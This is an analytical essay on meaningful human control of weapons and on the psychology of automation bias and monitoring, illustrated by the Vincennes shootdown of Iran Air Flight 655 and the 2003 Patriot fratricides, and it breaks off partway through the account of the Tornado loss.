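# Meaningful human control of weapons and the psychology of working with machines

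## What control over a weapon means and why psychology matters to it

Meaningful human control is the principle that a person should be able to understand, judge and change what a weapon does, not merely trigger or approve it. Diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over it since 2013, mostly in connection with weapons that find their own targets. The argument draws on the law of armed conflict and on psychological research, much of it from cockpits and industrial plants, into how people work with automatic machinery.

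A computer marks a vehicle on an operator's screen as a target, and the operator has a few seconds to approve or reject the attack before the vehicle moves out of reach. No missile is launched unless the operator approves, so in one sense the operator decides. But software picked the vehicle out of everything else on the road and determined which facts about it appear on the screen. If the operator has no other information and no time to look for any, pressing approve adds a human action to the attack but perhaps no human judgement, and it is unclear what the operator controls.

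### The critical functions

Many of a weapon's functions can be automated without raising concern. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, has narrowed the debate to selecting and attacking targets, which it calls the critical functions. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) says that selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and that attacking means using force against it, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it. By this definition, selection starts well before anyone chooses between possible targets, and software that determines which objects to track and label has already done much of the selecting.

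An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon fires when the readings match a stored "target profile". Such a system does not need artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, as do some of the close-in guns that ships use against incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not classify a missile as an autonomous weapon system merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already defined.

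Some lawyers define autonomous weapons more narrowly. Neslage (2015), in *Does "Meaningful Human Control" Have Potential*, separates them from automated weapons, which attack when something meets conditions set in advance. Neslage classes the Israeli Harpy, which can loiter for hours before it finds and destroys an enemy radar, as automated. The ICRC's 2016 paper reports that many experts see no clear technical difference between automated and autonomous weapons, and that both raise the same legal and ethical questions. The ICRC's approach seems more useful for questions of control, because whoever launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will hit or exactly when, whether it is called automated or autonomous.

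The operator at the console, though, is using a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and the ICRC leaves such systems out of its 2026 paper. That boundary makes sense for a proposed treaty on weapons, but it also means that a military can have a person decide on every attack and stay outside the definition while a machine does most of the selecting.

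### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's approval to attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image of a loop with an account of the person's causal role. A person in the loop acts as a gate, because the process produces no output without their contribution. A person on the loop acts as a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise continues. If the operator does nothing, perhaps from confusion or exhaustion, the weapon doesn't fire in the first case, but the attack goes ahead in the second.

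That difference is a reason to prefer gates where time allows. But a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate in this scheme even when it has become so routine that nobody is thinking about the decision. Baum and Laux say explicitly that a person needs the capacity, information and authority to make use of the right causal position, as well as the position itself. They also distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a machine and then compare the two from people who form it through the machine and could not hold the same judgement without it. This distinction matters for anyone who sees a battlefield only on a screen. The value of a second opinion depends heavily on which of these a person is doing.

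Both gates and switches can be part of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes, while the machine carries out the task. This is already the norm for autonomous weapons. The ICRC finds that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene, and that militaries mostly use them where there are no civilians, against missiles, radars and warships.

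### Where "meaningful" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of a British government promise. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only "a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements. It was published by Article 36, a British campaign organisation that shares its name with the treaty article obliging states to review new weapons. The organisation argued that a promise of "human control" means very little on its own, since a human always sets some parameters of a mission.

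Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and the reason why anything "has been suggested as a target". A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The requirement to know why a target was suggested applies to decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons, so the original idea also covered operators who use such software. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

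In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) based the concept on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From these they worked out what control over any technology depends on: predictable, reliable and transparent equipment; accurate information about the aim, the equipment and the setting; timely action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

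Much of the phrase's meaning depends on the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed in 2014 that people had begun to drop them, so that the phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over critical functions or over each attack. These are very different demands. A general who approves a week-long campaign has some control, but not over whether a drone attacks a truck it finds on the fourth day. Roff and Moyes insist on control at the lowest level at which someone must apply legal judgement. They worry that autonomy will broaden the notion of an "attack" until the commander who authorises one knows almost nothing about where the force will land.

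By 2016, according to the ICRC, there was broad agreement that humans must keep control of weapons, but much less clarity about why or about what makes control "meaningful". The United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", and others, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, proposed graded scales of control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition the term could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

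### What the control is for

One purpose of human control is to keep attacks lawful. Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, three of an attacker's duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

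Applying these rules requires judgements that depend on context. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements may look much alike to a sensor, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses legal protection for as long as the act lasts, but keeps it if the theft is for personal profit. An assessment can also quickly become invalid, since a wounded fighter can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

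Another purpose of human control is to keep people responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe the fear of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody answers for it because nobody chose that target. They also raise the concern that weighing civilian deaths against military gain is a moral judgement, and machines are not moral agents. Having an operator approve each strike does little to close the accountability gap if the operator has no realistic way to judge the strike. The approval records who gave it, but it may shift blame on to the person least able to prevent the mistake.

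The third purpose is respect for the people under attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) objected to giving machines a power over life and death that only humans had held, and the philosopher Peter Asaro has grounded the demand for human control in human dignity. On this view, even a perfectly accurate weapon would be unacceptable unless a person had considered whether the individual targeted should die. Sceptics can fairly ask, as Horowitz and Scharre do in effect, what problem remains if a weapon meets every requirement of existing law. People who answer differently will want different things from the operator, but each purpose gives the operator a job, and whether a person can do that job is partly an empirical question.

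### What an operator can notice and judge

The ICRC suggested in 2016 that the debate would benefit from focusing less on levels of autonomy and more on the person's role in targeting and the human-machine interface (the displays, alerts and controls that operator and system use to exchange information and commands). For its later report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, it consulted experts with experience of civilian systems. It made sense to draw on civilian experience because psychologists have spent decades studying people who supervise automatic systems, though a plant operator does not usually face an enemy who is trying to fool the sensors.

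Psychologists commonly distinguish two ways of thinking. Fast, automatic thinking lets people recognise a face, or a familiar pattern on a radar screen, with no sense of effort. People use slow, deliberate thinking to check a calculation or look for reasons why a first impression might be wrong. Neither is better in general, and a trained pilot's quick reaction can be excellent. But when people think fast, they tend to settle on the first plausible account and fill gaps with what they expect. Deliberate thinking takes time and concentration, which are scarce in combat, so an operator with only a few seconds at a console has to rely mainly on fast thinking.

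Judgement also depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see a dot moving south at a certain speed but not understand what it is, or may understand that but fail to anticipate where it will be in a minute. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

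Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying wholly on sensors and processors, and they hold that this pilot has meaningful control. If they are right, a shortage of time does not by itself rule out such control. In their account, control requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the act is lawful, and a properly tested weapon with a trained operator. A pilot who has flown the mission up to that moment knows much more about the context than someone who first learns of a target when it appears on a screen.

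During long watches, vigilance, the ability to keep attending to something on which little happens, fades quickly. Bainbridge, citing experiments published in 1950, put the limit at about half an hour even for highly motivated people. One possible explanation, which Young and Stanton offer in *Attention and automation*, is that attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task demands too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the experiments, found that people also monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A crew that watches a quiet screen for hours and then faces several alarms at once may have both problems in one shift.

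Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the screen labels a bus as a troop carrier and the operator approves the strike. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a family walks into the target area and no warning appears.

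Most of the classic evidence comes from older, simpler automation, but the bias seems to persist with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes both kinds of error in earlier work on aviation and monitoring, and concludes that the bias persists with AI tools in medical diagnosis and other fields. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a favourable view of AI. The stakes in labelling data are far lower than in war, but the effect of effort should worry anyone who designs a targeting screen on which approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation.

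Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must account for their decisions. Making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract the habit of anchoring on the first suggestion, but this takes time, which the machine was usually meant to save.

People also err in the other direction, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. This is called algorithm aversion. In a 1997 survey of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley described both errors, calling over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, though pride in their skill may explain this just as well as distrust. In targeting, algorithm aversion can also lead to deaths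 if an operator overrides a correct warning that civilians are nearby.

The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, rather than simply more suspicion. Suppose an image classifier works well over open desert at noon and badly in a crowded street at dusk. A well-calibrated operator relies on it in the desert and checks its output in the street. To do that, the operator has to know where the classifier fails. People learn this mostly from feedback, which operators don't get if they never find out what a strike hit.

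### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, tied many of these difficulties together in a short paper about industrial control rooms. She described an irony, meaning a result directly opposite to the one people expect. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, but automating the easy parts of the job leaves that same operator with the hard parts, which the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

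Operators who only monitor a machine can also lose the skills they need to take over from it. Manual skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may take over as a novice. Knowledge of how the process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and it is harder to recall when seldom needed. Yet a takeover usually comes when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Clinicians may lose skills in a similar way. One recent study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that three months after clinicians began working with AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6 per cent.

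Bainbridge saw problems with monitoring too, and called it "an impossible task". Because people cannot watch for rare faults for long, the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious problem is logical, because if a computer makes a decision faster than a person can, on more data and by more exact criteria, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and it is unclear what that judgement is worth if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

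She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She saw no useful role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds. The automatic response must then be reliable, and if engineers cannot make it so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to their own discipline and argue that any of its standard remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can enlarge the problem it is meant to solve.

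Applied to weapons, her argument implies that a person with formal authority over an attack lacks control if the time, the information or the design of the task prevents judgement. This claim can be tested, and it would be weakened if operators regularly caught a machine's mistakes within seconds using only the machine's own display. The claim is hard to apply when a crew makes a mistake despite having the correct data on the screen, because one has to work out whether the task prevented good judgement or the crew simply judged badly.

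## Iran Air Flight 655: a crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing normally along a civil air route to Dubai. The ship's radar and computers tracked the climb correctly throughout, but several of the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired because of those reports.

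The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The report is not the best guide to blame, because the American military was investigating its own sailors. It found no negligence and held that Iran shared the responsibility. But it is an unusually good record of what the machine measured. Aegis, the combat system that connects the cruiser's radar, computers, displays and missiles, records its data on tape. Navy engineers used the tapes to recover the aircraft's course and height second by second, along with the buttons that most operators pressed, but they could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers did at their own consoles.

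### Seven minutes

Iranian gunboats fired towards a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes that morning, and at 06:43 Greenwich time Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on the boats. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, four minutes after the ships opened fire and 27 minutes behind schedule.

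| Greenwich time | What Aegis recorded (distance in nautical miles) | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Some operators later remember hearing of fighters taking off |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | An operator checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | First radio warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator announces a military identification code and a possible F-14; another labels the track "F-14" on the large screens |
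| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an inbound F-14 and asks to fire at 20 miles; one officer tells the captain it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some operators later remember a descent beginning here |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | USS Sides, another frigate, sends the last warning on the civil frequency; calls of falling altitude follow |
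| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05; two missiles leave 17 seconds later |

The missiles struck 21 seconds after launch, when the aircraft was 8 miles away and at 13,500 feet.

The crew were busy with other things for most of this time. One of the ship's two main guns jammed at 06:50, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment across the control room. Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and reviewed the report, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

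Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited because his crew had picked up no radar emissions from it, as they might have from a fighter. He could not wait much longer, because the ship's defensive missiles became less effective inside 10 miles.

Aegis made no decisions about the attack. Its automatic alerts, which were set to warn of certain inbound tracks, did not go off. The officer who had to authorise the missiles pressed the wrong buttons several times, and each time his console returned to the prompt to select a weapon. Rogers then turned the key himself. He was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because there would have been no attack without him.

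### Reading altitude on an Aegis ship

The senior officers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square, on which every ship and aircraft appeared as a symbol with a line showing its speed and direction. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters, which is how "F-14" came to appear beside the airliner's symbol. The screens could not show altitude in real time.

To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select, or "hook", its symbol and read a small text panel on the console called the character read-out. This panel listed the track's number, identity, position, course, speed, altitude, identification codes, bearing and range. It gave only the current figure for altitude, so an operator had to remember it and look again to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

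The main display did not show altitude, even though Fogarty judged it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the Gulf was not hostile. Most of the other facts available to Rogers fitted an airliner and an attacker about equally well. The aircraft came from an airfield shared by civilian and military planes, was heading for the ship, emitted no radar signals that the ship could detect and did not answer warnings. A steady climb to cruising height fits a bombing run much less well, although Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked.

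Rogers did not look at the read-out. His own screen and hook were on the gunboats, which he considered the nearer danger, and he said his operators were better trained than he was to read the panel. He relied on the air-warfare adviser at his left, who did not check the panel directly in front of him either. According to Crist, a glance at it would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser told the investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had "no reason to doubt them".

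They relied on the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates on an internal voice circuit whenever it was free. His figures were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began to report that it was descending, and was shouting by the end. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Three other operators supported his account, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached it independently. Another operator, who last checked the altitude when the aircraft was 22 miles away, never saw it descend.

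### Three possible explanations for the descent

Fogarty offered a simple explanation for the last reports. As an aircraft approaches, its range falls with every update, from 15 miles to 14 to 13. If the coordinator called out only the range, listeners may have taken the numbers for altitude. Or he may have misread his panel and confused the two. Fogarty could not show that either had happened.

Some of the testimony was probably based on mistaken memory. One supervisor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at 6 miles. The tapes show the aircraft at that height and distance 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as the wreckage fell to the sea. This would explain his testimony, but not the calls that he and others heard before the launch.

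The remaining explanation is about track numbers. Aegis gives each aircraft a four-digit number, which ships share over a data link. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, but USS Sides had reported it as 4131, and within about a minute the computer on Vincennes switched to that number. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers later asked for an update on 4474 and was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. The report was accurate for a distant American jet, to which the computers had by then reassigned the number.

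Fogarty's finding that no track-number mix-up occurred covers only whether two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time. His timeline supports at least part of the mix-up account. At 06:51, a British destroyer transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away. A minute later, someone on Vincennes hooked (selected) track 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never flew much faster than 385 knots, but the ship's report after the shooting gave its speed as 445.

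In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) used regression and correlation to compare the recorded data with what witnesses remembered, and sided with the captain. The thesis found that failure to tell two aircraft apart was the most significant cause and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought.

Still, the track number doesn't explain everything. The computer dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after that five-second look, so the coordinator can hardly have been reading it when he made his last calls. My best reading of the evidence is that the wrong aircraft supplied the speed and perhaps the first impression of a descent, and something else sustained that impression despite the figures on the panels.

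### The signal from the airfield

The label "F-14" came from a separate error. Military and civil aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer an electronic challenge with a code. Navies call this system Identification Friend or Foe. All aircraft use Mode III replies, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. Aegis challenged the aircraft automatically and recorded only the Mode III code.

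The identification supervisor was also using a separate device, the remote control indicator, to challenge the aircraft manually. The device picks up replies only from one patch of sky, called the range gate. When the supervisor selected the airliner on his display, the gate was set over Bandar Abbas, where the aircraft then was. He had to move the gate himself to follow the aircraft, but he left it there for almost 90 seconds. During that time the device displayed Mode II, code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

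The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric ducting that morning was bending radio signals along the surface, so a weak signal from the airfield could have reached the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the voice circuit. The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again and got only the civil code, but the F-14 label remained.

The device misled the crew by displaying a real signal next to the wrong aircraft. Nothing on the display showed the supervisor that the gate and the target had separated. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the hooked track.

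### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. They suggested that the coordinator's errors might be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit, or perceive it as something that does. Once the coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, he expected to see it descend.

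The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had struck the frigate USS Stark the year before. Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in much the same waters in April 1988. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to commercial ones. A crew who had learned from those challenges would naturally expect any aircraft they challenged to be military, even though well over a thousand civil flights crossed the region each week.

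The same belief affected how the crew read ambiguous facts. They sent warnings on both the military and civil distress frequencies and took the lack of an answer as a bad sign. But the command had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil one. The adviser's screen showed the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line. The airliner was between 3 and 4 miles from the centre, well inside the route, but the officers counted its distance from the line against it.

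Scenario fulfilment is hard to confirm as a diagnosis because it can explain almost any misreading after the event. No recording exists of what the coordinator saw on his panel, and he would have made the same calls if he had simply confused range with altitude. The idea is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody caught the mistake. Anyone can misread a number, but several people let this misreading pass within seconds, and it agreed with what they already believed.

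The way Rogers had organised the control room also made a check less likely. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle a radio link to headquarters. A less experienced officer took over the post from which the air picture was normally coordinated. Fogarty found that the coordinator saw this officer as weak and took the lead himself. Too many people were using the internal voice circuit, and the crew had to switch channels as it degraded.

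### Whether the errors changed the outcome

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and he issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the information he passed on. According to the public version of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe doubted that any one piece of information would have been decisive and recommended cancelling the letter, and the secretary of defence did so.

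Crowe's argument deserves some weight. Standing orders told American ships in the Gulf to treat every track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy that was closing on the ship and not answering, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the airliner might have been shot down even if the crew had read the panels perfectly, because the rules presumed it was an enemy until shown otherwise.

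The crew of the frigate USS Sides followed the same aircraft on their own radar. One of them identified it as a regular Iranian passenger flight and said he told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the frigate's captain, David Carlson, thought the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison with USS Vincennes is not fair, because the airliner was not flying towards Sides and Sides was not in the gun battle. But it shows that people could draw the right conclusion from this sort of data in the time available.

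Carlson did not pass his assessment on because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his. He was right about the radar, but he could not tell from that what the crew believed.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) use Flight 655 to illustrate algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output in favour of their own incorrect judgement.

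Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this was left to human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis measured height, speed and course and logged transponder codes. A well-informed person could have inferred from these data that the aircraft was an airliner, but no display identified it as one. The large screens showed it as "F-14" because a crew member had typed that label.

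Fogarty makes a weaker claim, that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used the data in the Aegis system as his only source of tactical information. This implies that the recorded data were better than the spoken reports, but not that the system produced a judgement that the crew rejected.

Even as Kahn and colleagues define it, algorithm aversion requires a recommendation that someone can reject. There was none on Vincennes, and there is little sign that anyone distrusted the equipment. The coordinator seems to have believed that he was reporting what it showed. The adviser came closest to aversion when he preferred trusted colleagues to the panel in front of him, but he neglected the panel without doubting it.

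One could make at least as good a case for automation bias. The supervisor accepted a single reading from the remote control indicator and announced it without considering which area the device was receiving signals from, and Carlson kept quiet because he deferred to a more advanced radar. The main failure, which neither label covers, was that people passed a wrong statement to one another while their consoles showed the correct figure. The example takes up one sentence in the paper by Kahn and colleagues, and their experiment does not depend on it. The distinction matters mainly because it changes the remedy. If the crew had rejected correct advice, the remedy would be to teach crews to trust the machine more, but that would not have helped an officer who never looked at it.

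### The Navy's answer: TADMUS

After seeing a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended more work on the displays, including showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty asked for research into stress.

The Navy took up both questions in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to the Vincennes and Stark incidents. The Office of Naval Research sponsored it, and laboratories in San Diego and Orlando did the work, using a simulator in which teams of officers played out air-defence scenarios. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, describes the programme's aim as applying recent decision theory to the design of a decision aid.

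That theory came from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings. The designers of the display drew on two ideas from it. In recognition-primed decisions, an expert sees that a situation resembles a familiar type and acts on the first workable response, without comparing options. In explanation-based reasoning, which people use when the situation is unfamiliar or the evidence conflicts, they build a story that accounts for the facts and then judge how coherent it is. Both ideas fit what went wrong on Vincennes, where the crew recognised a pattern too early and then kept to their story despite the evidence.

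*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype, which had six modules that worked alongside the ship's normal displays. One plotted the history of an aircraft's height and range, so an officer could see a climb as a rising line without having to remember earlier figures. Another set out the evidence for and against competing explanations of what the aircraft was. It was meant to counter scenario fulfilment by keeping conflicting facts visible after the crew had settled on a story.

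Before testing the prototype, the researchers watched experienced officers work through tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore with existing equipment. The equipment did not support the officers well, and they occasionally lost track of the situation. The researchers then ran scenarios with eight teams of expert officers, who used the current system with or without the prototype. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early on, sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

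These results are encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample, and taking more defensive action is an improvement only when the threat is real. On 3 July the right action was to hold fire, so a display that makes crews readier to act would help only if it also made them better at recognising harmless aircraft. The drop in clarifying messages probably means that officers understood more at a glance, but on Vincennes one more question about altitude might have exposed the mistake.

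In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans for the last phase of the TADMUS programme, which would study how to combine the decision aid with team training. Combining them seems sensible, because the correct altitude was already available on Vincennes to anyone who looked at the panel.

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, that for control to be meaningful an operator must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation sufficiently, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them. The supervisor with the misplaced range gate lacked the first, at least in practice, and Rogers lacked the second. The third hardly applies, because the machine had made no targeting decision, unlike in the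 Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Rogers had the authority to decide whether to fire, and he used it with some restraint. To use it well, he needed to check what his crew were telling him, but he had no time to read the panel showing the figure that would have let him do so.

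## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: supervisors of a fast automatic system

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen on board. The errors began with Patriot's computers, which reported enemy missiles where there were none, and the people supervising them let the engagements go ahead. In the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, Aegis had measured Flight 655 correctly and the crew misreported it.

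### From radar track to launch

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, 18 countries operate it. A battery consists of a radar, several launchers, generators and an engagement control station, where two or three operators work.

The radar detects an object and the computer follows it as a "track". The computer checks the track's speed, height, path and origin, and whether it keeps to the routes set for friendly aircraft. The battery also sends an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge. The software uses all this information to classify the track as an aircraft or some type of missile, and a symbol appears on the operators' screen.

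The crew should then add what they know from other sources, decide whether the track is hostile and check whether their rules allow them to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These are the gate and the switch that Baum and Laux describe. In either mode the crew can abort the missile in flight.

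Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works much lower, in crowded air, where a track is far easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode is also close to all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does.

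When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle each step. Hawley says the Army came home very confident, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

The evidence for that confidence was poor. Bode and Watts cite official claims that Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, and a congressional report that put the success rate below 9 per cent. One Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran after a timing error built up in a Patriot computer that had been running too long. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not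 expect crews to run the computer so long without a restart. After the war the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

### The Tornado

The best public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. It dates the Tornado's loss to 23:48 on 22 March 2003 (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait). Some later works, including ones by Bode and Watts and by Scharre, give 24 March.

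The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their display, coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. They got no reply to an IFF challenge. The crew fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

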